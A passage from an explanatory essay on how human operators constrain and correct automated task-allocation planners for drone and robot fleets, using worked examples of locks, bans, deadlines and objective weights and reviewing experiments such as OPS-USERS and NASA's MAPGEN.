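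If every drone needed 38 seconds of manual control every 380 seconds, the fan-out would be ten. The operator of ten such drones would have no free time and would fall behind whenever two needed help at once. Repairs add to the load. Moving A to task 2 takes one command, but the swap takes two, and the operator also has to check later that the planner has not undone it.

Reducing the fleet may not immediately lower an operator's workload. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) had 34 people, across two studies, monitor simulated swarms whose size changed between episodes. Small changes in size hardly affected performance, but after a small decrease, people continued to feel a higher workload. A large change in either direction seemed to reset this lingering effect. Participants only monitored the swarms, so the studies don't show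 how reassigning drones would have added to their workload.

Designers have tried to make manual control occasional. The main operator in *MOSAIC* (2026), a system for teams of exploration robots, can create, move, assign or delete points of interest on a map and can change a single robot's navigation goals. The robots otherwise work autonomously, and the system is designed to keep the operator's workload low as the team grows. However, the survey *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) cites work by Wong and Seet which found that supervising more robots raises workload and can reduce situational awareness, while more automation may make operators complacent. An operator who rarely intervenes may therefore not notice when intervention is needed.

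Another option is to share the corrections among several people. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) compared matching robot failures to suitable operators with choosing operators at random. Matching raised the share of failures resolved in time from 69 to 85 percent and cut the average completion time from 633 to 572 seconds. Operators on the robots' own site succeeded almost every time under both methods, so the choice of operator mattered mainly for the others. This approach helps with robots that have stopped working, but two operators who reassign working drones in the same fleet can undo each other's changes.

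### Corrections that leave the cause in place

An operator who corrects a planner by hand may have to repeat the correction on every similar mission. If the planner sends A to task 1 because it gives exposure too little weight, a swap fixes this flight but leaves the weight at 0.25. Even after the same swap on ten similar missions, the planner would start the eleventh with A1 B2 C3. Similarly, the assistant that postponed a meeting almost 50 times was correctly applying a rule it had learned. Each delay made sense on its own, but the rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else, and the repeated delays didn't change it.

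The same problem occurs when the planner's model is missing a fact. In the earthquake rescue, the operator can turn the heavy robot away, but the model still represents the building as safe, so the planner may send the next nearest robot.

Sometimes the operator has good reason to leave the model unchanged. If A's camera is the only one that can identify what is at task 2 today, the planner's general balance between speed and exposure may still be sound. Changing a weight to get A there would affect other drones and later missions, even though the reason applies to only one flight.

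## Locking assignments and adding constraints

An operator who wants drone A on task 2 for one flight can lock that assignment. The planner then keeps A there when it recomputes, and the operator doesn't have to change the weights.

In the example, the lock produces the plan A2 B3 C1, which scores 3.25 points worse than the original and also moves C off task 3. A second lock can keep C on task 3, which changes the plan to A2 B1 C3 and makes the score another 0.5 points worse. The operator could have made the same plan by swapping A and B by hand, but the locks preserve it through the next replan.

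Those two locks leave the planner nothing to decide, because B has to take the remaining task. A bigger fleet gives the planner more options, but locks reduce them quickly. With ten drones and ten tasks, one lock cuts the number of possible allocations from 3,628,800 to 362,880, and five locks cut it to 120. An operator who locks every drone whose new task looks odd may end up doing most of the planning.

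### Looser constraints than a lock

In the example, the operator objected to A flying to task 1. Locking A to task 2 resolves the objection, but the operator may not particularly care whether A does task 2. The table compares the lock with other constraints, each added separately to the original problem.

| Constraint | Allocations left | Planner's choice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | A1 B2 C3 | 12.5 |
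| Lock: A does task 2 | 2 | A2 B3 C1 | 15.75 |
| Ban: A may not do task 1 | 4 | A2 B3 C1 | 15.75 |
| Limit: no flight may exceed 3 points of exposure | 3 | A2 B1 C3 or A3 B2 C1 | 16.25 |
| Deadline: a drone reaches task 3 within 4 minutes | 2 | A1 B3 C2 | 13.25 |

The lock and the ban give the same plan now but can give different plans if flight times change. If A's flight to task 2 becomes a minute longer, the ban lets the planner switch to A3 B2 C1, which scores 16.25 and still keeps A off task 1. The lock holds the planner to A2 B3 C1, which then scores 16.75.

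Both of them also send B to task 3, where it collects four points of exposure, as many as A would have collected at task 1. That is fine if the operator was protecting A in particular, perhaps because it carries the only good camera. If the operator thinks four points is too much for any drone, the lock has only moved the problem to B. The limit on exposure addresses that objection directly, but it makes the plan half a point worse.

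A deadline restricts when a task happens and leaves the choice of vehicle to the planner. Here only B can reach task 3 within four minutes, so the deadline has the same effect as locking the task to B. A time window sets both an earliest and a latest time. Suppose task 1 must not start before minute 3. A would arrive after two minutes, so the window rules A out only if it cannot wait.

The operator can also require a task without choosing a vehicle. This matters when the planner may leave tasks out. If C breaks down, A and B can do only two of the three tasks, and the pair of assignments with the lowest total is A1 B2, at 6.75, which drops task 3. If the operator requires task 3, the planner chooses A1 B3, at 8, and drops task 2 instead, so an operator who wants both tasks done has to require both.

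If a planner always finds the best allocation, adding a constraint can never improve the score, because the planner could already have chosen any plan that satisfies the constraint. Any score lost to a lock is what the operator gives up to act on knowledge that the planner's formula leaves out. An approximate planner, such as an auction, can miss the best plan, so a lock can sometimes improve its score. With the weight of 0.75 from the first section, the auction ended at A3 B1 C2, one point worse than the best plan. Locking A to task 1 would lead the same auction to the best plan, A1 B2 C3.

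### How a planner applies a lock

In a mixed-integer linear program, a lock is one extra equation. *A Task Allocation Framework for Human Multi-Robot Collaborative Settings* (Lippi, Di Lillo and Marino, 2022) extends the earlier program for a worker and robot arms so that the worker can request or refuse a task. A request fixes the 0-or-1 variable for that worker and task at 1, and a refusal fixes it at 0.

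The demonstration job was packing grapes into a box. After the first task, the worker pressed a button to decline his next one. The current plan no longer met the constraints, so the solver computed a new one and redistributed the remaining tasks. It did not change tasks that someone had already started. Robots in a fleet need a similar rule, since locking one drone's assignment should not normally make another abandon a delivery halfway.

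In an auction, the software can enforce a lock by giving the locked vehicle an unbeatable bid. Suppose A has such a bid on task 2 in the example, at the original weight. B loses task 2 and bids 5.75 on task 1, which beats C's 5.5. The auction ends at A2 B1 C3, so C stays on task 3, whereas the central optimizer moved C under the same lock. An operator therefore can't tell from the lock alone which other drones will move.

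Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues (2015), in *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*, added locks to an algorithm called max-sum. It represents the problem as a graph, with a node for each drone, a node for each task and a line for each pairing that the planner may use. Messages pass along the lines. For each choice *x* open to drone *i*, task *j* sends a number *r*, which reflects how good the outcome could be if the drone made that choice and the others then chose as well as possible. The drone adds up the numbers from all the tasks connected to it,

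*z*ᵢ(*x*) = Σⱼ *r*ⱼ→ᵢ(*x*),

and takes the choice with the highest total. The values behind the messages depend on travel time, the priority of the task and how well the drone suits it.

When the operator assigns drone *i* to task *j* by hand, the software reduces the drone's choices to that one task and deletes every line between the drone and the other tasks. The drones then exchange new messages until they settle on an allocation, and the other drones divide the remaining work among themselves. The algorithm can respond similarly to a lost drone by removing its node.

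### Correcting the planner a second time

Ramchurn and colleagues tested this with 20 pairs of people from several university departments. Each pair used six simulated drones to search for 20 hidden targets in runs of up to ten minutes. One person allocated tasks, and the other watched the camera feeds and labelled targets. In the manual runs, the first person assigned every drone. In the mixed runs, max-sum proposed an allocation, and that person could change parts of it and have the algorithm fit the rest around the changes. Every pair did both kinds of run twice, once with all six drones working throughout and once with three dropping out at unexpected moments.

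The planner saved a lot of manual work. Mixed runs took an average of 32 fewer mouse clicks than manual runs when drones dropped out, and significantly fewer when no drones were lost. The table gives the average number of manual assignments per run and the workload that the people allocating tasks reported on NASA's TLX questionnaire.

| | Manual, no losses | Mixed, no losses | Manual, three drones lost | Mixed, three drones lost |
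|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual assignments | 27.4 | 5.7 | 24.5 | 4.9 |
| Reported workload | 28.9 | 35.2 | 31.0 | 29.9 |

People reported a workload 6.3 points higher with the mixed system than with manual allocation when nothing went wrong, but only 1.1 points lower when drones dropped out. The interaction was statistically significant (*p* = 0.024), though most of it comes from the increase in the runs without losses. Fewer clicks evidently did not mean less work, and the interviews suggest that people put some of the saved effort into watching the planner. One participant watched each new allocation "from the corner of my eye, just to make sure".

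The planner made no significant difference to the number of targets found (*p* = 0.642), whether or not drones dropped out. When drones did drop out, pairs completed an average of 5.9 tasks with the planner and 2.6 without it. The difference was significant only for tasks that consisted of flying to a single point (*p* = 0.041), and it narrowly missed significance for all tasks together (*p* = 0.052). Results with the planner varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.1, so a few very productive pairs may account for much of the average.

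The order of the runs complicates these comparisons. Half the pairs started with the manual system and half with the mixed one, but the planner's effect on the number of targets found depended on which system came first. Performance also declined over the session, and every pair did the run without losses before the run with losses, so the effect of losing drones is hard to separate from tiredness.

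The most useful finding about intent is a qualitative one from the interviews. Participants who replaced one drone with another sometimes disagreed with how max-sum then allocated the remaining drones, and they changed those allocations by hand as well. The planner had applied the first correction, but participants disputed the changes it made in response, which were of the same kind as C's move from task 3 to task 1 when the operator locks A.

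Their complaints about the planner help explain why. Participants said that it didn't account for their task priorities or avoid areas they had already searched. Locking one drone's assignment doesn't give the planner this information, so it made the same kind of mistake again when it reallocated the others. Ramchurn and colleagues did not count how many of the five or so manual assignments per run were second corrections. They take the low total as a sign that people accepted the planner's allocations. But people also helped their partner label targets on the other screen, where they could not see the plan, so they may not have noticed some unwanted changes.

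Some participants worked around the missing information by sending two drones to an important area in case one dropped out, knowing that the planner would reassign the other. Others asked for conditional instructions, so that they could say in advance what should happen if a particular drone failed. Operators cannot do this with a lock, because a lock applies to a specific drone and has no effect once that drone is gone.

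### Required tasks and trial plans

The MIT test bed OPS-USERS avoids most conflicts over individual vehicles by not letting the operator assign them. The operator decides which tasks the plan must include, and the vehicles bid for them using CBBA. To search a neglected area, the operator clicks on it and creates a search task with a priority and a time window. The vehicles then have to rearrange their plans to fit it in.

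The operator can test a change before approving a plan and sending it to the vehicles. The ground station runs its own central copy of the planner and shows three schedules side by side: the one the vehicles are following, the one the software proposes, and a working version. When the operator drags an unassigned task into the working version, the software computes how this would affect the area searched and the tasks at each priority level. If the task cannot fit, the software removes it from the working version.

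Cummings and colleagues measured what people added to this system. Participants ran four simulated vehicles, including an armed aircraft, in three ten-minute missions to find moving targets, track the hostile ones and destroy them. The software prompted them to look at a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. For comparison, one person completed 27 more missions, deliberately accepting every plan at once and never creating a search task.

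The operators who worked with the planner changed about 30 percent of its plans. They found up to 50 percent more targets than the obedient operator, and more than 20 percent more at every prompting interval. They also searched up to 30 percent more area when prompts came every 30 or 45 seconds, but not when prompts came every 120 seconds. They made no measurable difference to the number of hostile targets destroyed (*p* = 0.974) or to tracking, which the software already did successfully 79 to 99 percent of the time. People seem to have helped most with judging where a target might be hiding, which the vehicles did poorly because of their short planning horizon.

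These results come from nine of the experiment's 31 participants. A statistical clustering showed that only those nine had followed the instruction to review plans when prompted. Cummings and colleagues dropped the other 22 from this analysis, partly because the nine had performed significantly better. The 50 percent figure therefore compares the best third of the operators with software that nobody redirected. It shows that adding tasks and adjusting plans can help a great deal when operators do it well, but not how much an average operator would add. The paper cites earlier research in which operators who refused to work with the automation made the whole system perform worse, so the average benefit across all 31 could be much smaller, or negative.

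The comparison also bundles several things together. The nine could create search tasks, change the proposed schedules and choose when to look at them, while the obedient operator could do none of this. Some of the gain may come from new search tasks rather than from changes to how the planner treated existing ones. (A later experiment on the same test bed isolated a different kind of control, over the weights.)

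NASA gave its Mars planners similar tools for real missions. The rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed in January 2004, and each needed a new activity plan every Martian day, drawn from a list of requests that was deliberately longer than the rover could complete. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes the software that helped write these plans. MAPGEN scheduled one rover at a time, so it did not choose between vehicles, but its operators used constraints in much the same way. They could have the software plan everything, insert selected requests into the existing plan, or place one activity as near as possible to a chosen time.

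The operators rarely used the first option, in which the software built the whole plan in one go, although its plans included nearly as many observations as possible. An operator had to defend the plan before a meeting of scientists and engineers, and a plan built this way was hard to explain. It could also be worse in ways that the model left out. The operators preferred to add a few requests at a time and check the result. MAPGEN was still in daily use for both rovers more than two years after the landings, according to *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*. This shows that operators could rely on this way of working under time pressure, though nobody ran the same missions without it for comparison.

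NASA has considered the same arrangement for astronauts, who will have to change their own schedules when they are too far from Earth to wait for an answer. Zheng (2023) suggests having the computer manage constraints while the crew member keeps overall control of the plan.

### When no plan satisfies every constraint

Constraints that are each reasonable can be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose the operator locks A to task 2, bans C from task 1 and sets the four-minute deadline for task 3. Any two of these leave a workable plan. With all three, A is on task 2 and only B can meet the deadline for task 3, so C is left with task 1, which it is banned from doing.

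The operator has to give up one of them, and the choice matters.

| Constraint withdrawn | Resulting plan | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lock on A | A1 B3 C2 | 13.25 |
| Ban on C | A2 B3 C1 | 15.75 |
| Deadline for task 3 | A2 B1 C3 | 16.25 |

If the planner resolved the conflict itself by dropping whichever constraint worsens the score most, it would remove the lock on A. A would then fly to task 1, which the operator had objected to. The score isn't enough to decide which constraint to drop, because the operator added the constraints for reasons it does not include. The software can still help by working out all three alternatives and showing them to the operator.

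Real conflicts are much harder to display. MAPGEN could present what its developers call a minimal nogood, a set of constraints that cannot all hold at once but could if any one were removed. The three constraints above form one. During the rover missions, a nogood could contain hundreds of constraints, because each activity broke down into smaller steps with their own timing rules. Operators found nogoods useful while entering constraints, but only the software's developers used them while the plan was being built.

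Bresina and colleagues tried to shorten these explanations. One step hides the details of an activity when only its total length matters, and another merges chains of durations and timing rules into a single item. Together, these steps usually shortened the examples by a factor of ten, but an operator in a hurry could still face dozens of items. Bresina and colleagues call the need for better explanations the clearest lesson of the project. OPS-USERS gives much simpler feedback when a task drops out of the schedule, but the feedback is the same whether the cause is a shortage of time or fuel or a conflict with higher-priority tasks.

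Sometimes the best response is to show a plan that breaks the rules a little. The Air Force Satellite Control Network gives US satellite operators time on antennas at nine ground stations. According to Barbulescu, Howe and Whitley, it typically receives 500 requests a day, more than 100 of which conflict with others. In 2006, human schedulers prepared each day's schedule about a week ahead. They repaired a schedule produced by software and negotiated compromises with the customers.

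Earlier optimizers for this network tried to minimise the number of requests left out, known as bumps. This could exclude a long maintenance job altogether, since removing one long job makes room for several short ones. Howe and Whitley (2006) report in *Advancing Air Force Scheduling through Modeling Problem Topologies* that conversations with the schedulers convinced them to include every request, allow two requests to overlap on the same antenna, and minimise the total overlap instead. No antenna can serve both requests at once, so a schedule with overlaps is infeasible as it stands, but a scheduler can often fix a small overlap by asking a customer to finish a few minutes early.

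The limit of one satellite per antenna is physical. The start and end times that customers requested were more negotiable, but only the people in the negotiations knew by how much. An operator who sets a four-minute deadline for task 3 may have similar slack in mind. C could get there in five minutes, but a planner that treats the deadline as absolute will rule it out without reporting how close it came. Reporting that C would be "one minute late" would let the operator decide whether to accept the delay.

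This works when a person repairs the schedule before anyone acts on it, as happens a week ahead in the satellite network. It would not suit the ban on the medical team's area, because a plan that broke the ban only slightly would still put a drone over the casualties, and nobody would have time to negotiate with a fleet that replans every few seconds.

### Constraints that outlive their reason

A lock stays in force until somebody removes it, even if the reason for it no longer applies. Suppose the operator locked A to task 2 because of a gun near the route to task 1. The gun then moves away, and A's exposure on that route falls from four points to zero. The original plan, A1 B2 C3, would now score 11.5, but the planner keeps A2 B3 C1, at 15.75, because it has a record of the lock and none of the gun. The lock now makes the score 4.25 points worse, up from 3.25.

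The plan still satisfies every constraint after the reason for a lock has gone, so nothing on the operator's screen looks wrong. A designer could give each lock an expiry time or tie it to a condition, such as the presence of a gun. The software could also periodically run the planner without the lock and show the difference in score. A growing difference doesn't prove that the reason has gone, but it can help the operator choose which locks to check.

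Removing a stale lock may not undo its effects. In the framework by Lippi and colleagues, the solver recomputes when the current plan breaks a constraint, when its estimated cost shifts by more than a set amount, or when tasks or resources change. Withdrawing a refusal meets none of these conditions, because the old plan still satisfies the remaining constraints and its estimated cost is unchanged. Under these rules, the system would keep the old plan even if a better one had become available. An operator who removes a lock should be able to request a replan at the same time.

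The software can also produce stale constraints. A flight rule might forbid a rover to drive while its arm is moving, so MAPGEN had to put the two activities in some order. The order was often arbitrary, but the software kept it as a constraint. When the operator later tried to insert another activity, its timing rules could clash with these earlier choices, and the software would refuse the insertion. When the operator moved an activity by hand, the software preserved the order by pushing other activities along ahead of it. The developers later added a "super-move", which suspended the arbitrary orderings until the operator had finished moving the activity.

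### Keeping the rest of the plan still

Operators who lock one drone usually want the others to keep their tasks unless there is a good reason to move them. They could lock every other drone too, but that might leave no workable plan. The penalty from the second section is more flexible. At a little over half a point for each drone that changes tasks, it would keep C on task 3.

The same penalty would not protect a change that the operator made by hand. If the operator swaps A and B and the planner recomputes before they have moved, returning to the original plan saves 3.75 points and reassigns two drones, so the penalty would have to exceed 1.875 points per drone to prevent it. A penalty that high would also block many useful changes, such as one that reassigns two drones and saves 3.5 points. Locking the drones that the operator chose and applying a small penalty to the rest avoids both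 problems.

MAPGEN applied a version of this idea to the timing of activities. It kept a reference schedule of when each activity had been planned before the latest change, and searched for a new plan as close to that schedule as possible. When the operator moved an activity, the software updated the reference schedule, so it tried to preserve the operator's changes along with everything else. The Barrel Allocator, a US Air Force scheduling tool for transport and tanker aircraft, had a similar aim. According to *Mixed-Initiative Resource Management*, it could fit in a new high-priority mission by reassigning aircraft selectively while minimising changes to the existing plan.

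Without some measure of this kind, a good optimizer may change far more than it needs to. Howe and Whitley found that very different satellite schedules often had the same score, since the score only counted bumps or minutes of overlap. In *Trading Places*, Barbulescu, Howe and colleagues (2004) compared methods for this problem, and a genetic algorithm did best. Howe and Whitley's later experiments traced its strength to making large changes to the schedule at each step. Such changes are useful for finding a first schedule, but after a small correction, the algorithm could return a completely different schedule that scores equally well. The many ties also suggest that operators can lock some assignments without lowering the score.

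A penalty still gives no guarantee. MAPGEN's users asked for a way to freeze part of the day, or a chosen group of activities, so that the software could not change it. They also wanted to break rules temporarily while they rearranged a plan. The developers designed a way to switch constraints off and on, but never got the chance to build it.

A more basic limit was that the rover scientists could state requirements but not preferences. They could require a spectrometer reading between 10:00 and 15:00, but not ask for it as close to noon as possible. They could require three images of the atmosphere to be at least half an hour apart, but not ask for the widest spacing available. An operator could approximate a preference by narrowing the allowed times, checking whether a plan still existed and adjusting again, but Bresina and colleagues considered this too slow and crude. They began adding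 preferences to MAPGEN, which raised the question of how to combine many preferences into one score.

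## Changing the weights of the planner's goals

The usual way to combine several preferences into one score is a weighted sum, and the planner in the drone example already uses one. For an allocation *x* and *K* goals, the objective function is

S(*x*) = *w*₁*f*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₖ*f*ₖ(*x*), with *k* = *K*.

Each *f* measures how poorly the allocation does on one goal, in units such as minutes or points of exposure, and each *w* is the weight of that goal. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling them all doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. The example therefore fixes the time weight at 1 and leaves only the exposure weight to adjust. The exposure weight is the number of minutes of flight that count as much as one point of exposure.

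Changing the weights suits an operator who thinks the planner gives too little priority to limiting exposure, both on this mission and on later ones. However, it is hard to predict which plan a given weight will produce.

### Why a small change often does nothing

Suppose the operator raises the exposure weight in steps. The table gives the score of each plan.

| Exposure weight | A1 B2 C3 | A1 B3 C2 | A2 B3 C1 | A2 B1 C3 or A3 B2 C1 | A3 B1 C2 |
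|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | **12.5** | 13.25 | 15.75 | 16.25 | 17.5 |
| 0.5 | **15** | 15.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 18 |
| 0.75 | **17.5** | 17.75 | 19.25 | 18.75 | 18.5 |
| 0.875 | **18.75** | 18.875 | 20.125 | 19.375 | **18.75** |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 21 | 20 | **19** |
| 1.5 | 25 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 22.5 | **20** |

Tripling the weight on exposure from 0.25 to 0.75 doesn't change the plan. Just above 0.875, the planner switches from the fastest plan to the safest, and all three drones change tasks at once. The scores change smoothly with the weight, but the planner has only six plans to choose from, so its choice stays the same until another plan's score falls below that of the current plan.

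The threshold between a faster plan and a safer one is the extra minutes the safer plan takes divided by the exposure points it saves. A3 B1 C2 takes 7 more minutes than A1 B2 C3 and saves 8 points, so its threshold is 7/8, or 0.875. A larger fleet has more possible plans and usually more thresholds, but the chosen plan still changes in jumps.

An operator who raises the weight and sees no effect cannot tell how much further to raise it before the plan changes. The software could calculate this and show in advance that raising the weight to 0.875 would mean seven more minutes, eight fewer points and new tasks for three drones.

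The threshold also moves during the flight, because each minute again brings a drone a minute closer to its own task and a minute further from the others. One minute after take-off, the original plan needs 7 more minutes and A3 B1 C2 would need 20. If exposure has not changed, the threshold has risen to 13/8, or 1.625. A weight of 1 would have redirected the whole fleet at take-off, but now it redirects no drone. (All these thresholds are for a central optimizer. The auction from the first section switches at two-thirds, where B starts to outbid A for task 1.)

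Sudden changes may also affect the operator's judgment. *Human-automated path planning optimization and decision support* describes an experiment in which people planned paths with software under time pressure. A small change of input that produced a very noticeable change in the path could lead them to poor solutions. They were not dividing tasks among a fleet, but the jump at 0.875 is just as noticeable.

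### Efficient plans that no weight selects

The operator originally objected to sending drone A to task 1. Raising the weight past 0.875 takes A off that task, but the drones then need 17 minutes in total. The plan A2 B3 C1 would also take A off task 1, with a total of 14 minutes and 7 points of exposure, but no weight makes the planner choose that plan or any other with A on task 2.

A2 B3 C1 is still an efficient (or Pareto optimal) plan, meaning no other plan is at least as good on both goals and better on one. All six plans are efficient, but the weighted sum can select only two of them.

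The reason is the exchange rate between minutes and points. Moving from the fastest plan to A2 B3 C1 adds 4 minutes and saves 3 points, or 1.33 minutes per point. Moving to A3 B1 C2 adds only 0.875 minutes per point. Any weight high enough to make A2 B3 C1 better than the fastest plan therefore makes A3 B1 C2 better still.

The same result appears on a graph that plots each plan as a point, with minutes on one axis and exposure on the other. All points with the same score lie on a straight line, and the weight sets its slope. To find the lowest score, the planner in effect slides this line towards zero until it touches only one plan. The line joining the fastest plan to the safest passes below all the others. At 14 minutes, for example, the exposure on that line is 5.4 points, while A2 B3 C1 has 7. Whatever its slope, the sliding line therefore moves past all the other plans before it moves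 past at least one of the fastest and safest plans.

*A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) examines this way of searching for efficient solutions, in which an engineer repeatedly minimises a weighted sum with different weights. Besides leaving gaps, the method does not turn evenly spaced weights into evenly spaced solutions. In the example, weights of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25 give the fastest plan three times and the safest twice. Das and Dennis later developed a method that spreads its solutions evenly.

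An operator can reach the missing plans with a constraint. If total exposure may not exceed 7 points, the planner chooses A2 B3 C1 at the original weight. A designer can also replace the sum with another formula. Shaikh, Goodrich and colleagues, in *Interactive multi-objective path planning through a palette-based user interface*, find efficient robot paths by minimising

max over *k* of λₖ |*c*ₖ(*x*) − *z*ₖ|

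Here *c* is the cost of a path on one goal, *z* is the reference value for that goal, and λ is its weight. If *z* is the best value that any plan achieves on that goal, it is 10 minutes for time and 2 points for exposure in the drone example. The formula scores each plan by its largest weighted excess over these values. With weights of 1 for time and 0.75 for exposure, A2 B3 C1 is 4 minutes and 5 points over. These count as 4 and 3.75, so the plan scores 4. Every other plan scores at least 5.

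| Plan | Minutes | Exposure | Exposure weights that select it in a sum | Exposure weights that select it by worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 B2 C3 | 10 | 10 | below 0.875 | below 0.125 |
| A1 B3 C2 | 11 | 9 | none | 0.125 to 0.57 |
| A2 B3 C1 | 14 | 7 | none | 0.57 to 1 |
| A2 B1 C3 or A3 B2 C1 | 15 | 5 | none | 1 to 2.33 |
| A3 B1 C2 | 17 | 2 | above 0.875 | above 2.33 |

With this formula, the operator can move from fast plans to safe ones in steps, but it gives no credit for improving any goal other than the worst one.

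Narrower weights also help. If the operator is worried about A in particular, the planner could weight A's exposure separately and leave the others at 0.25. The plan changes to A3 B2 C1 when A's weight rises just above 1.19, which leaves B on its task and takes two minutes less than the safest plan. A weight can also apply to part of a map, like the priority regions that operators set in a DARPA tunnel contest.

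### What the numbers measure

A weight's effect depends on the units of the quantity it multiplies. If someone rescales exposure so that one old point equals ten new ones, a weight of 0.25 has the effect that 2.5 had before. The planner then switches to A3 B1 C2, although nobody has changed the weight. If flight times change from minutes to seconds, exposure has almost no effect on the plan.

Shaikh and Goodrich (2017), in *Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette*, remove the units by rescaling each goal so that the worst efficient plan scores 0 and the best scores 1. This makes the goals comparable but does not ensure that a weighted sum favors a compromise. In the example, minutes run from 10 to 17 and exposure from 2 to 10. After rescaling, the fastest plan scores 1 for time and 0 for exposure, and the safest scores the reverse. An operator who asks for an equal balance therefore gets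 a tie between these two plans, and all the plans in between score worse.

Rescaling also makes the effect of the weights depend on which plans are available. If the operator bans C from task 2, minutes range only from 10 to 15 and exposure from 5 to 10. With equal weights, one point of exposure now counts as much as one minute, where before it counted as much as seven-eighths of a minute. By adding the constraint, the operator has unknowingly changed the tradeoff between time and exposure.

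*Coevolving Collection Plans for UAS Constellations*, by Stouch, Zeidman and colleagues, describes SPARTEN, a planner for groups of surveillance drones. The user rates the importance of each goal from 0 to 10. The goals include coverage, bad weather, sensor performance and the military value of the terrain. Because the scores on these goals are spread differently, the software ignores the size of the differences when it compares two plans. It only checks which plan is better on each goal, then adds up the weights of the goals on which each plan is better.

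Ignoring the size of the differences between plans prevents a goal with a wide range from dominating, but an operator may care about those differences. If time and exposure were the only goals, the one with the higher weight would decide almost every comparison. If that were time, a plan that was one minute faster would beat one with eight fewer points of exposure. SPARTEN has ten goals, so several minor ones can together outweigh a major one. This makes the effect of a weight less extreme but harder to predict.

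SPARTEN always gives collision avoidance a high priority, regardless of the user's weights. When it compares two plans, it checks for collisions before it evaluates the goals. However, the user does set the weight for staying out of restricted zones. If that weight is low, the software may choose a plan that enters a restricted zone in return for better coverage, which is the same risk as with the devalued task near the medical team.

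### An experiment with adjustable goals

*Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) tested how people use adjustable weights during a mission. Thirty people, mostly students, each ran the four simulated vehicles of the OPS-USERS test bed in the same kind of search-and-strike mission as before, with ten hidden targets.

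The adjustable planner could pursue five goals: covering area, carrying out search tasks the operator had created, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. One group of ten participants had a planner with fixed goals. Another ten could select one of the five at a time, and the last ten could select any combination. Selecting area coverage, for example, made the vehicles ignore the operator's search tasks and stop tracking targets they had found.

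Selected goals had a weight of 1.0 and unselected goals had 0.05, except for destroying hostile targets, which had 0 when unselected. A goal with a weight of 0.05 can still affect what a vehicle does when it has no better work. At that weight, the planner might assign a strike to an armed aircraft with nothing else to do because the strike would add 0.05 to the score, whereas at 0 it would add nothing. Clare and colleagues only let operators switch goals on or off because people who start from a given number tend to adjust it too little.

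Each participant flew two 20-minute missions. In one, the rules of engagement stayed the same. In the other, they changed every five minutes:

- Cover as much area as possible to find new targets, and destroy nothing.
- Search the two southern quadrants, track known targets as a second priority, and still destroy nothing.
- Track all targets closely, then save fuel, then destroy hostile targets.
- Destroy all hostile targets.

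Participants could not express the ranking in the third set of rules with either adjustable version. Those who could choose only a single goal could select only tracking, and those who could combine goals could select all three but had to weight them equally.

The three groups did not differ significantly in total area searched, targets found, time spent tracking or hostile targets destroyed, but they did differ in other ways. The table gives averages for the mission with changing rules, taken from Clare's 2010 thesis on the same experiment, *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*.

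| | Fixed goals | One goal at a time | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found in the first five minutes | 5.8 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Correct answers to questions about the mission | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Unknown targets correctly relabelled | 47% | 77% | 90% |
| Own performance, rated 1 to 5 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Own confidence, rated 1 to 5 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Participants who destroyed a target while the rules forbade it | 0 | 3 | 0 |

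The questions and the relabelling measured situational awareness, or how well participants knew what was going on. Across both missions, participants who could combine goals did significantly better than the fixed-goal group on both measures. They also replied faster to two of the messages in the changing mission. Clare and colleagues suggest that choosing goals kept people involved in the mission.

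The single-goal group found the most targets in the first five minutes (*p* = 0.02). One of the five goals almost exactly matched the orders at that point, which were to cover area and find targets. However, the groups did not differ significantly in the area they covered in that time, so it is unclear how the weight would have produced the extra targets.

All three participants who broke the rules by destroying a target too early were in the single-goal group. The planner could assign a strike only if the participant had selected that goal, and the participant also had to approve the launch. Participants in this group changed the goals an average of 28.3 times per mission, against 12.4 for those who could combine goals. Clare and colleagues think the extra changes made errors more likely. This is plausible, but there were only three breaches, and if they had fallen on participants at random,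 all three would have landed in the same group about 9 percent of the time.

The fixed-goal group had the opposite problem. Their planner kept proposing strikes while the rules forbade them, and all ten participants had to cancel at least one by hand. The other twenty participants made only one cancellation in total. The cancel button also relabelled the target as unknown, and many participants never changed the label back, so the researchers left this group out when they compared targets destroyed in the changing mission. Setting a goal's weight to 0 spared the other groups these manual corrections because it worked as a ban on planning strikes.

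Clare warns that the analysis involved about 36 statistical tests, so a couple would probably look significant by chance. After a strict correction for this, the combination group's self-ratings are still significantly higher than the fixed-goal group's, and the difference between 28.3 and 12.4 changes is also still significant. The findings on early targets and situational awareness are no longer significant.

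The fixed planner also used a different formula, which rewarded the number of tasks assigned, weighted by priority, and penalised time lost in switching. The five adjustable goals were closer to the measures the researchers used to judge performance. Clare and colleagues leave open whether participants improved on what software could do alone or simply set better weights than the original designers had. A planner with the five new goals and well-chosen fixed weights would be an obvious further test.

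Despite the higher ratings, satisfaction with the plans did not differ significantly between the groups, and one participant who could combine goals wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." Participants had only a short training session and knew little about how the planner worked, which may explain part of the frustration. But an operator who wants a particular assignment and can change only the goals still has to search for a setting that produces it. In the drone example, an operator who wanted A on task 2 could search indefinitely without finding one.

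OPS-USERS does not let anyone assign a task to an individual vehicle, so the experiment compares ways of setting goals. It does not directly test whether adjusting weights works better or worse than reassigning vehicles.

### Whose goals the weights serve

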